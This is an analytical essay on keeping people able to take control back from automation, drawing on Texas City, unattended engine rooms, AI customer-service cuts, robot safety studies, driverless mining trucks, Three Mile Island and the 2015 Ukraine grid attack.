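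Suppose a control room has six operators and routine work takes up the time of four, which leaves enough spare time to handle an upset that needs two extra people. Automation then halves the routine work, and the company cuts the staff to three. Routine work now takes the time of two people, so each operator is as busy as before, but the spare time is only one person's, too little for the same upset. If the automation also fails during the upset, the routine work it was doing returns, and the three operators have to do the work of six.

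Workload peaks when people have to take over from AI, so a company that sets staff numbers by the average load will be short of people when it needs them most. To avoid this, it has to pay people who seem to have little to do on ordinary days. Demirer and colleagues' model of AI chains also leaves out these peaks, because the firm in it minimizes average working time.

The oil company Amoco considered this choice in 1994, according to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The consultancy McKinsey compared staffing at two Amoco refineries, one of them in Texas City, with an industry benchmark. Cutting 18% of the jobs would save $22 million to $33 million, and cutting 31% would save up to $61 million. The crews would then be "lean", with nobody extra to cover absences or peaks in work such as emergency shutdowns.

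### One operator for three units

BP took over the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco. In 1999 BP's chief executive told the company's businesses to cut cash costs by at least 25% within about two years. The head of one refinery considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target.

The target led managers to combine control rooms, according to the CSB investigators' presentation *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007). One board operator, who runs the process from the screens, then did the work of two. BP later gave the same operator a third unit. By BP's own assessment, running all three units in steady conditions took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift.

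That left little time for anything unusual. If each unit took an equal share of the 10.5 hours and a start-up doubled the work on one of them, the total would rise to 14 hours. Doubling is a cautious assumption, because the CSB cites research in which workload more than doubled during upsets.

People at the refinery had foreseen the problem. When BP merged the two posts in 1999, its safety review recommended a second board operator for critical stages of start-ups and shutdowns. A 2001 review of the third unit called for two board operators at every planned start-up. But managers adopted a rule that brought in a second operator only for certain activities. The union complained about staffing in 2000, and in November 2004 an experienced supervisor warned managers that one board operator was not enough to run the three units safely, especially during upsets.

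The cuts also reduced training for rare events. Between 1998 and 2004 the training department for Texas City and BP's neighbouring plants shrank from 28 people to eight, and computer courses replaced much of the classroom teaching. The board operators on these three units had no simulator to practise on.

### The start-up on 23 March 2005

After a month of maintenance, operators were restarting a 52-metre tower that separates lighter liquids from heavier ones. BP's guidelines called for experienced extra help during start-ups, when incidents were ten times as frequent as normal, according to Amoco's own data. But two technicians who knew the unit were working elsewhere. The one supervisor who knew it left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody took over. Another experienced operator was busy with contractors and two trainees. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days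 in a row.

The night shift had already put liquid in the tower and left only a vague line about it in the logbook. At 9:51 a.m. the day shift began pumping in more. The board operator had closed the outlet valve after a confused exchange about which storage tanks were full. For about three hours, liquid went into the tower and little or none came out.

The level gauge covered only part of the bottom 2.7 metres, and technicians had calibrated it wrongly. Its reading slowly fell as the tower filled, which the operator thought was normal for a tower heating up.

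| Time | Level according to the gauge | Actual level, as the CSB later calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 2.4 m | 48 m |

A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Dirt covered the glass through which workers could have checked the level by eye. The tower had no interlock or trip to stop the flow when the level got too high.

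The operator could still have worked out that the tower was filling by comparing what went in with what came out. At 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving. The second figure was wrong because the outlet was shut, but even by those numbers the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour. The two readings were on different screens, the control system did not calculate the difference, and BP had not trained its operators to do so.

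Pressure in the tower rose, and the crew released some of it without finding the cause. Just before 1 p.m. hot liquid finally began to flow out, heating the liquid coming in. The tower's contents expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14 p.m. About 196,500 litres escaped through the relief valves, mostly into a drum whose stack was open to the air, and liquid shot out of the stack. The vapour caught fire six minutes later, probably from an idling truck. The explosion killed 15 people in and around contractors' trailers nearby and injured 180.

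### Did the budget cuts matter?

The CSB lists understaffing among the conditions that led to the operators' mistakes, but nobody can show that a second board operator, who would have seen the same false level, would have prevented the explosion. Operators had also filled the tower beyond the gauge's range in 15 of the previous 19 start-ups, so a second operator might have considered it normal. But a second operator could have run the other two units, leaving the first to concentrate on the tower with more time to compare the flows.

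The evidence that the operator was overloaded comes from estimates of the workload, not from any moment when the operator was too busy to respond. The CSB concluded that neither phone calls nor a safety meeting of about 25 people beside the console was likely to have distracted the operator. It gave more weight to tiredness, which can make people focus on a symptom, such as high pressure, and miss its cause.

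BP accepted responsibility for the accident but disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety. A spokesman said the company's own investigation had not identified funding or budget decisions as root causes, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007). The CSB's chairwoman, Carolyn Merritt, replied that cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest in newer equipment were key factors. After the final report, BP repeated its "strong disagreement" with many of the findings, according to EHS Today's *BP, OSHA Respond to Texas City Report* (2007).

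BP also stressed that following the written procedure would have prevented the explosion. One step was to put the outlet valve on automatic, which would have let liquid out. But operators had often ignored that step in earlier start-ups and managers had not corrected them, so the procedure was a poor substitute for a second person.

The documents link the budget target quite directly to the merged post, but less directly to the broken instruments. Supervisors postponed repairing the level gauge because the maintenance schedule had no time for it. However, a 2002 analysis for BP had already attributed the refinery's poor reliability to a decade of lower maintenance spending.

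The CSB asked the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, to make companies review the safety effects of job and budget cuts, as they already must for changes to equipment. By March 2025 this was the only one of the investigation's 26 recommendations still open, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

### What carries over to AI

Texas City involved computer control and job cuts, not AI. Computer control allowed one person to run several units from one console, and the budget target led managers to rely on that. The CSB does not describe a new machine that replaced the second operator.

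Trying to save money can also stop a company from installing useful automation. In 2004 the refinery's managers wrote that, where possible, they would rely on people and operating rules rather than buy new hardware. A device that shuts off the flow to an overfull tower saves no wages, so a company that automates only to save labour has little reason to install it.

The staffing problem remains with AI because it does not depend on the technology. A company that uses AI to let one person supervise three processes still has to decide who will help when one of them goes wrong. Better software might reduce the peak workload. At Texas City, a screen that subtracted one flow from the other would have helped. But before a company cuts the other posts, it would still need to test whether one person can cope when something goes wrong.

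### How ships came to leave their engine rooms empty

Shipping companies also automated to save money, but international rules eventually set conditions for leaving an engine room empty. The first automated ships became popular in the 1960s as costs rose, according to Maritime Reporter (2020). Many ships now have nobody in the engine room at night, and an on-call engineer responds to alarms.

In 1971 the United Nations shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), set out what a cargo ship should have before its crew leaves the engine room empty. Its *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* starts from the fact that an engineer who leaves the room can no longer see, smell, touch or hear trouble developing. The measures cover much of what that engineer would have done.

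| What an engineer in the room could do | What the recommendation called for instead |
|---|---|
| See or smell a fire | A fire detector that checks itself for faults and alerts both the bridge and an engineer |
| Notice water collecting at the bottom of the ship | An alarm for an unusual level or rate, and a warning if an automatic pump runs too often |
| Stop a machine that has lost its lubricating oil | Automatic shutdown, with an override on the bridge for the main engine |
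| Start another generator | A standby generator that starts and connects itself |
| Work the machinery by hand | Manual controls, and enough crew to staff the engine room again |

Without the warning about the pump, a pump that starts by itself could hide a leak for hours by keeping the water level normal.

Under the recommendation, the officer on the bridge should also be able to see that someone has accepted an alarm and is dealing with the fault. If the engine's automatic control fails, the propeller should keep its set speed and direction until someone takes control locally. That gives the engineer time to reach the engine room and find out what is happening.

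Two other conditions for leaving a ship's engine room empty would have made a difference at Texas City. The equipment has to prove reliable in operation before the authorities agree to an empty engine room. The authorities should also make sure that the ship carries enough people to staff the engine room again if an essential alarm or control fails, so the crew is sized for that takeover rather than for an ordinary night. At Texas City, BP merged the posts first and never fully adopted the reviewers' condition of a second operator at start-ups.

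Binding international requirements for unattended engine rooms took effect on 1 September 1984, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. A checklist in the International Chamber of Shipping's *Engine Room Procedures Guide* has crews leaving the engine room confirm that standby engines are ready, that no alarm is active or switched off without the chief engineer's permission, and that the bridge knows they are going. Under the Dutch government's *ItoRO no.17 UMS requirements*, crews must test the arrangements every four months.

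### Did ships become less safe?

Accident records show no sign that smaller crews made ships less safe, but they are weak evidence. MarineLink's *Study Finds No Causal Link Between Crew Size And Maritime Safety* summarizes a two-year study that the US Coast Guard commissioned from the National Research Council. Over 30 years, the typical crew of a new US ship had fallen from about 45 to between 20 and 24. Accidents and injuries had fallen substantially over the last 20 of those years.

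According to the National Academies report, the study could not settle the question because the accident databases did not readily show how many people were on each ship. Without those numbers, the researchers could not properly compare small crews with large ones. The figures also cover crew cuts in general, not just empty engine rooms, and better equipment could have hidden any harm from having fewer people.

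Some operators, unions and regulators told the researchers that smaller crews neglected maintenance and were more tired. Others worried that the loss of entry-level jobs had left crews less skilled. The National Academies found too little data to prove or disprove any of this.

Newer evidence suggests that engineers now do part of the night watch during their rest time. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analysed more than 40 million alarm events on 11 vessels. On ships with unattended engine rooms, alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods, according to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*. Fewer than half of the vessels stayed within the recommended limit of 30 alarms an hour. Some crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or bypassed the alarm circuits.

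Eleven vessels are a small sample, and these figures do not show whether any accidents followed. But they reveal a weakness in the call-out system, which depends on an engineer who is rested and still takes alarms seriously. If most alarms are trivial, the engineer may be tired and may have stopped taking them seriously. Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* reported that a professional body for marine engineers asked IMO in January 2026 for separate performance standards for engine-room alarms.

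### Companies that replaced customer-service staff with AI

More recent cases come from customer service, where mistakes do far less harm. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

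The bank reversed the decision in August and apologized. It admitted that it had not adequately considered all relevant business needs and that the jobs were not redundant. The affected staff could stay in their jobs, move to other roles or leave. If the union's account is right, the bank's mistake was counting the calls the bot had removed but not the calls people still had to handle.

The Swedish payments company Klarna handed over far more work. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

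Klarna only partly reversed course. It restored the option of talking to a person but kept the assistant, and by November 2025 it put the assistant's work at the equivalent of 853 full-time staff. The automation of simple requests therefore held. The figure is Klarna's own, and it measures the amount of work done, not how well the assistant handles difficult cases.

Both companies found out within weeks or months that they needed more people, because customers complain when they wait too long or get poor answers. Texas City had 19 start-ups between 2000 and 2005 without a disaster. A company that cuts the people it needs only in rare emergencies can go years without any sign that it has cut too many.

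Customer-service staff are also easier to bring back than plant operators. The Australian bank reversed its decision within about a month, while it could still offer people their old jobs. Klarna had to recruit, but for work that people can learn fairly quickly. The board operator at Texas City had six years' experience, including four start-ups, and still lacked the training to recognize an overfilling tower. A refinery that wanted to bring back an operator with that much experience would have to find one elsewhere or wait years for a new one to gain it.

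## What happens when the most dangerous tasks go first?

Organizations that automate the most dangerous work first can start with the tasks that injure workers or with the functions that prevent disasters. Companies use industrial robots and driverless trucks partly to keep people away from danger. They use automatic shutdown systems where a slow or mistaken response could destroy a plant.

### Do robots reduce injuries?

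Some of the best evidence on injuries to workers comes from the United States. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) uses injury records that the workplace safety regulator collected between 2005 and 2011 from about 80,000 employers a year, mostly in hazardous industries. The records did not show which workplaces had robots, so the researchers estimated how many robots each area was likely to have from its mix of industries in 1990 and the national number of robots per 1,000 workers in each industry. To separate the effect of robots from other changes in American industry, they predicted the spread of robots in the US from the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries.

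An extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year for every 100 full-time workers, or 16% of the average. In manufacturing the reduction was 28%. Areas that gained more robots after 2005 had not already been improving faster in the late 1990s, which makes it more likely that the robots caused the drop in injuries.

Injuries serious enough to keep people off work did not fall. The estimate was a slight rise, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 6% unlikely. The benefit came from a drop in less serious injuries, such as those that put a worker on lighter duties. Gihleb and colleagues cite a warning that employers may report days off work unreliably.

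Three other studies also found fewer injuries, but their results on deaths differ. *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared US states. *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025) studied manufacturing in the European Union. *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (VoxDev, 2025) summarizes research on Chinese cities by Luo and colleagues.

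| Study | Increase in robots | Injuries or accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gihleb and colleagues, US | 1.34 per 1,000 workers | 16% fewer | Not studied at work |
| Ang and colleagues, US | 10% | 0.9% fewer | 1.3% more |
| De Simone and colleagues, EU | 10% | 1.96% fewer | 0.066% fewer |
| Luo and colleagues, China | 1 per 1,000 workers | 0.25 fewer serious accidents per 1,000 people | 0.035 fewer per 1,000 people |

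Ang and colleagues estimate that automation prevented about 33,000 injuries a year in the US between 1996 and 2010 but added 42 deaths. When they put a monetary value on both, the cost of the added deaths offset 14% to 27% of the benefit from fewer injuries.

Robots striking people cannot explain 42 extra deaths a year. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) used a keyword search of national records and found only 41 deaths involving robots in 26 years. The search will have missed some cases, but probably not hundreds. Automation may have made other work deadlier, or the states with more robots may have differed in some way the analysis did not capture.

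According to the Chinese estimates, robots account for about 70% of the fall in accidents and deaths between 2013 and 2019, a very large share for one technology. In Europe, De Simone and colleagues found benefits only in high-tech industries and in countries with strong protection for workers. Robots may therefore reduce injuries partly because of how employers use them.

When robots take over the most dangerous tasks, an employer can offset some of the safety benefit by having people do the remaining tasks faster and more often, as Amazon's warehouses show. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes a study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran that compared warehouses with and without robots. The robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, the tasks most likely to break a bone. Warehouses with robots recorded 40% fewer severe injuries, such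 as broken bones, but 77% more of the sprains and strains that don't keep people off work. Workers posting online described more repetitive work and targets two to three times as high as in the older warehouses.

### Who still goes near the machine?

Someone still has to clear jams, clean sensors and find out why a robot has stopped. Fortune (2019) interviewed an Amazon worker whose job was to enter the robots' fenced area and pick up fallen goods. The worker wore a belt that made nearby robots stop and others slow down or change course, but could hear robots moving without seeing where they were.

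Maintenance was linked to 24 of the 41 deaths that Layne found. Of the 17 cases that described the maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. Better records may explain part of that rise, because accident descriptions became much longer from 2011.

These deaths show where the remaining danger lies, but not how risky an hour of maintenance is, because nobody recorded the hours. Injury counts have the same problem. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims. The yearly number fell by 51% over the period, and claims for long absences fell by 61%. About three quarters of the claims involved robotic arms that share a workspace with people. Because claims fell while robots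 became more common, working near a robot probably became safer, although the researchers did not know how many robots Ohio's employers had.

Severe robot accidents still happen. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 in US reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet.

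### Driverless trucks in Australian mines

Mining companies have used driverless trucks in open pits for more than a decade. By 2022 there were 1,070 worldwide, 706 of them in Australia, according to Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*. The trucks keep drivers away from collisions and sometimes from other dangers. For example, nobody was inside one truck when lightning struck it and a tyre exploded, damaging the cab.

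It is less clear how much safer the trucks are. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that truck incidents fell by more than 90% over four years at a BHP mine in Western Australia that was introducing driverless trucks. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), which they cite, gives a far smaller difference in its summary. Driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours, about 11% fewer than the 968 for trucks with drivers. Both figures could be right, since one describes a change over time and the other compares averages. But the 90% figure is not good evidence that a driverless truck is ten times safer than one with a driver.

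Pascoe and colleagues also found that the causes changed, from the driver's awareness as the most common hazard for trucks with drivers to the condition of the road, including objects on it, for driverless trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found a similar problem in official summaries of 53 incidents with driverless trucks, ten of which involved trucks losing their grip on wet roads. A driver might have noticed the water or felt the truck begin to slip, and slowed down. An engineering analysis of one slide concluded that the truck had operated as designed.

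In 18 of the 53 incidents, a person drove another vehicle into a driverless truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes one from 2014. On a night shift, a control-room operator directed a truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The turning was in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of a water cart coming the other way had a screen for following the truck's route but did not realize the truck was about to turn. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h when it detected the cart, and it could not stop in time. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries.

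The regulator's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a later incident in which two workers were trying to recover two driverless trucks that had stopped after a trailer providing the wireless network failed. The trucks were still connected, but they had stopped because the control system was keeping a safety zone around nearby vehicles that had lost contact. Staff believed that the trucks themselves had lost their connection and could not restart on their own.

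While the two workers walked up to the trucks to drive them away by hand, colleagues were deactivating the disconnected vehicles. When they deactivated the last one, its safety zone disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off. One worker got into a cab and took control, and the other jumped out of the way. Neither was hurt.

Lights on the trucks showed which mode they were in, but the workers had not looked at the lights and did not fully understand how the trucks behaved in each mode. In 2021, WorkSafe Western Australia recommended clearly defined safe states, recognizable from outside, in which people may approach a truck. It also suggested moving stopped trucks by remote control so that people would not have to walk up to them.

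Handing truck driving over to AI made the ordinary mining shift safer, but it also created a new task. Workers now occasionally have to approach a stopped machine that might start again, which requires knowledge that driving a truck does not teach. Many mines will need to train people for this, even though they employ fewer drivers.

People in a control room also know only what the instruments measure. The IMO recommendation on empty engine rooms addressed this by listing alarms to replace the engineer's eyes, ears and nose. But designers can add alarms only for the signs they think of, and workers may never have written down that they judged a machine by its smell. When the instruments are unclear, someone has to go and look, often when the danger is greatest. The control-room operator at Institute could not see whether the vent was blocked, and the two colleagues sent to check were the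 people who died.

A simple device can protect a worker who enters a robot's cage. Opening the gate cuts the power, and the worker locks the switch off before going in. Applying the same principle to a whole plant can prevent disasters.

### How does an automatic shutdown work?

An automatic shutdown, or trip, needs sensors, a fixed rule and equipment that makes the plant safe, such as a valve that cuts off the feed to a vessel. Engineers often choose a valve that compressed air holds open against a spring. If the air or electricity fails, the spring closes the valve, so many faults in the shutdown system stop the plant rather than leave it unprotected.

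Many nuclear reactors use the same idea. In a pressurized-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the fuel. When sensors detect excessive power, dangerous pressure or another listed condition, the system cuts the current and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds, absorbing neutrons and stopping the chain reaction.

A single sensor might miss a real danger or shut the reactor down for no reason, so designers install several and decide by a vote among them. Suppose there are three sensors that fail independently, and each has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of giving a false signal during some period.

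| Rule for shutting down | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor gives the signal | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of the three sensors to agree reduces both kinds of error by a factor of more than 30. The benefit shrinks if the sensors share a weakness. If 5% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a technician miscalibrating them all, the chance of missing a danger rises from 0.03% to nearly 0.08%. Designers try to avoid this by using different types of sensor and separate power supplies.

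Because a shutdown system may wait years before anyone needs it, it can break without anyone noticing. Staff have to test it. If hidden faults occur at a low, constant rate of λ per year and staff test the system every T years, the average chance that it will not work when needed is about

λT / 2

because a fault lies undiscovered for half the interval on average. With one hidden fault every 50 years and a yearly test, the system would fail one time in 100. Monthly tests would reduce that to about one in 1,200.

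The formula assumes that staff test the system properly and leave it working. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but staff did not understand that it needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, and they had not fitted one. The tank overflowed and the petrol vapour exploded.

### Why not leave it to the operator?

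Some failures develop too quickly for a person to stop. If the flame in an industrial furnace goes out, fuel keeps flowing into the hot chamber and can explode. A flame detector can shut the fuel valve within seconds. In that time, an operator might notice the alarm but would hardly have time to decide whether it was real.

Bainbridge argued that plants need a reliable automatic response to such failures whatever it costs, and that nobody should build a plant if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with a few actions they have practised until they can do them without thinking. They need frequent sessions on a realistic simulator to maintain this skill, and it helps only if the designers foresaw the type of failure.

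Nuclear designers also set a minimum time before the plant may depend on its operators. Under the international guidance that Lackman and Söderlund describe, automatic safety systems should handle any foreseen accident alone for the first 30 minutes. This gives operators time to work out what has happened without rushing to a conclusion and making things worse. The control room must let them follow what the safety systems are doing.

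The 30-minute rule limits what designers can demand of operators. It doesn't by itself forbid them to act sooner, and a plant could meet the rule while giving them a switch that turns everything off. Designers have to decide separately whether to provide that switch.

Another advantage of starting a plant's automation with fixed shutdown systems is that they act so rarely that operators lose little daily practice. But these systems handle only the first moments of a shutdown. In a nuclear reactor, someone or something has to keep cooling the fuel, which still produces about 6% of its full heat just after the chain reaction stops and roughly 1% several hours later.

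### Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Without that water, the steam generators couldn't carry enough heat away from the reactor, and the pressure in its cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to lower it. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped and shut the reactor down, as designed.

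The relief valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open.

Backup pumps started automatically to supply the steam generators, but no water got through because someone had left two valves closed. An operator noticed after eight minutes and opened them.

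About two minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough to trigger the emergency cooling system. Two pumps began pushing roughly 3,800 litres of water a minute into the reactor's cooling system, enough to replace what was escaping. About two and a half minutes later, the operators switched off one pump and cut the other to less than 380 litres a minute.

They did this because the water level was high and rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that normally holds some water under a cushion of steam. The steam controls the pressure, and their training had stressed not letting the tank fill completely, since they would then lose that control. No instrument directly measured how much water was in the reactor itself.

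The leak was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the water level there rose while the reactor was losing water. Other signs were just as easy to misread.

| What the operators noticed | How they interpreted it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light was off | The valve was closed | The signal was off, but the valve was stuck open |
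| The pressurizer was filling | The system had too much water | Steam was pushing water into the tank |
| The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot | Heat remained from its brief opening, and the valve had leaked before | Cooling water was still escaping |
| The main coolant pumps were shaking | The pumps might be damaged | They were pumping a mixture of water and steam |

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to separate the important ones from the rest. In the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the cooling water escaped. The operators shut down the shaking pumps, two after 73 minutes and the other two after 100. That stopped the flow through the reactor, and the water around the top of the fuel soon boiled away.

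At 6:22 a.m., after a supervisor from the next shift had arrived, staff closed a second valve that blocked the leak. By then the fuel was severely damaged, and the damage worsened because they did not restore full emergency cooling for about another hour. Nearly half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactive material reached the public.

A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been relatively minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also blamed their training, the control room, and the companies and regulators that had failed to learn from earlier events. In 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. Those operators found the leak after about 20 minutes, and their reactor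 had been running at only 9% of full power. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed new instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

### Who should be able to override whom?

The automatic system was right at Three Mile Island, but the operators were able to overrule it within five minutes. A 30-minute lockout would have kept the emergency pumps running while they investigated. A lockout based on time alone might not have been enough, since the leak lasted well over two hours. If the operators had still believed after half an hour that the system was too full, they could have made the same mistake then.

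A better condition for letting people stop the cooling is evidence that the reactor no longer needs it. After the accident, US regulators told plants of this design to keep emergency cooling on until, among other things, the water was at least 28°C below its boiling point. Operators could check this from pressure and temperature, and that check would have exposed the mistake at Three Mile Island. The Swedish plant that Lackman and Söderlund visited has a similar condition built into its machinery. Its operators can intervene in the system that isolates the reactor only if the sensors show certain readings.

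One of the two possible mistakes was also much worse than the other. Too much cooling water could have made the pressure hard to control and damaged some equipment, but too little melted the core. When the possible harms are this uneven, it makes sense to let either a person or a machine start a safety function but to require strong evidence before anyone stops it.

This rule fails if the automatic action can cause a disaster. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software pushed the nose down when a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Pilots on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, tried to counteract the software but failed, and 346 people died. A crew in flight has no equivalent of dropping a reactor's control rods and waiting, so they need a quick and obvious way to switch the automation off.

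People also need a way to do the work themselves when the automatic equipment fails. In 1989 a turbine broke apart at the Vandellos nuclear plant in Spain and started a fire. The reactor shut down automatically, but the fire melted the pipes that carried compressed air to the valves, and sea water flooded part of the reactor building. According to Lackman and Söderlund, the temperature came within 5°C of the point where the plant could have lost all cooling. Each air-driven valve also had a handwheel, and the staff used these to restore the cooling by the next day.

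Handwheels like those at Vandellos would not have made the Three Mile Island mistake any easier, provided the valves responded to them only when the automatic drive had failed. Plants can restrict people's ability to cancel a safety function while still letting them perform it themselves.

Lackman and Söderlund report that since Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the nuclear industry has tended to automate more and to give operators fewer ways to stop safety functions. They also warn that accident records give a biased view of people. Investigators write reports about operators who made an accident worse, but usually nobody records the operator who prevented one. Three Mile Island is strong evidence that skilled people can wrongly cancel a working safety system, but we can't tell from it how often they rightly cancel a faulty one.

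### Could a learned model do the interlock's job?

Most current AI systems are learned models, which get their rules from data rather than from an engineer. Such a model could take in hundreds of readings at once and might recognize trouble that no fixed limit would catch. At Texas City, for instance, no single reading showed that the tower was overfilling, but the flows in and out together did.

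A model is much harder to test than a simple interlock, though. Suppose an interlock shuts a valve when the level passes 80%. A technician can raise the signal gradually and check that the valve shuts at 80%. Because the rule depends on one number, this test covers almost everything the interlock can do. A model that takes 50 readings, each with only ten possible values, has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them, and a correct answer for one input doesn't guarantee a correct answer for a similar one. If the company retrains the model, it has to repeat the tests.

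A typical interlock also stops the plant when it loses power. A model that meets a situation unlike anything in its training data will usually still produce an answer, and the answer may look normal. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", which is difficult to arrange for such a model. Having several models vote doesn't solve the problem, because three copies of one model would make the same mistakes, and even different models may share blind spots if they learned from the same records.

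The deeper difficulty is that emergency tasks produce few records. Adjusting the ENEOS Materials column once every 15 minutes produces about 35,000 examples a year. If each plant needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, 100 similar plants would together produce ten examples a year. At that rate, collecting the roughly 3,000 failure-free uses required by the earlier reliability calculation would take about 300 years.

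Working safety systems make the data even scarcer, because they stop the process before an accident develops. The records therefore end before the events on which the model most needs data. Engineers can simulate those events, but only for failures they already understand well.

The two senses of danger-first automation therefore have different implications for AI. Tasks that endanger workers, such as driving a truck or welding a car body, are often frequent, so they produce plenty of data, and a single mistake usually does limited damage if people stay clear. Functions that prevent disasters rarely have to act, by design, so a company that gives them to AI first is using AI where it has the least evidence and where a failure would do the most damage. Fixed interlocks suit these functions because engineers can justify them from the physics of the plant, without a record of past disasters.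 Official guidance on AI in industrial control and ENEOS Materials' rules both keep AI separate from the safety barriers.

A company could still add a learned model on top of the interlocks and let it shut the plant down early, but never block or delay a trip. If the model missed a danger, the plant would be as well protected as before, as long as the staff didn't relax because of the model. The main drawback would be false alarms. Suppose the model checks the plant every minute and wrongly orders a shutdown on one check in 100,000. In ten years it would make about 5.3 million checks and stop the plant unnecessarily about 53 times.

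Each of those shutdowns would lead to another risky start-up. Staff might also start bypassing the model, as the operators at Institute bypassed an interlock that got in their way. The company could let the model sound an alarm instead of stopping the plant. That would avoid the needless start-ups, but an operator would again have to take the right action in time.

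## What has kept people able to take control back?

For people to take over from machines, an organization needs enough trained staff, equipment that works by hand, information that does not depend on the failed system, time, and people with the authority to act. Lacking any one of these can make a takeover fail. The operators at Three Mile Island had the controls and the authority, but their instruments were misleading. At Texas City, BP had left one person at the controls of three units.

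A cyberattack can test people's ability to take over across a whole company at once, while an accident usually tests it in one control room. The attackers may also disable the tools people need to take over.

### Ukraine's power distributors, 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional distributors in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers, the large switches at substations that connect customers to the grid. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reconstructs the attack. It was published by SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information. The attackers had entered the distributors' office computers through infected email attachments more than six months earlier. They stole passwords, learned to use the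 distributors' control software and then used it to disconnect at least 27 substations.

*Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that operators watched the cursors move across their screens. The attackers had changed the passwords, so the operators could not log back in. They also erased computers, cut the backup power to a control centre and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so even an operator with a working computer could no longer close the breakers there from the control room.

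Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. They restored power everywhere within three to six hours, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. The control systems took much longer to recover. All three distributors were still working under constraints in late February 2016, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government report from the cybersecurity agency CISA. Sobczak and Behr found that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks.

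Earlier automation had made the attack possible. SANS and E-ISAC considered the three distributors especially interesting targets because staff could open breakers at many substations remotely from control rooms. But the distributors had kept breakers that a person could close on site, and enough staff to reach them. SANS warned that companies that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their grids this way.

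The crews probably had practice restoring power too, because power cuts were common in the mostly rural areas that two of the distributors served. But none of these accounts describes the crews' training.

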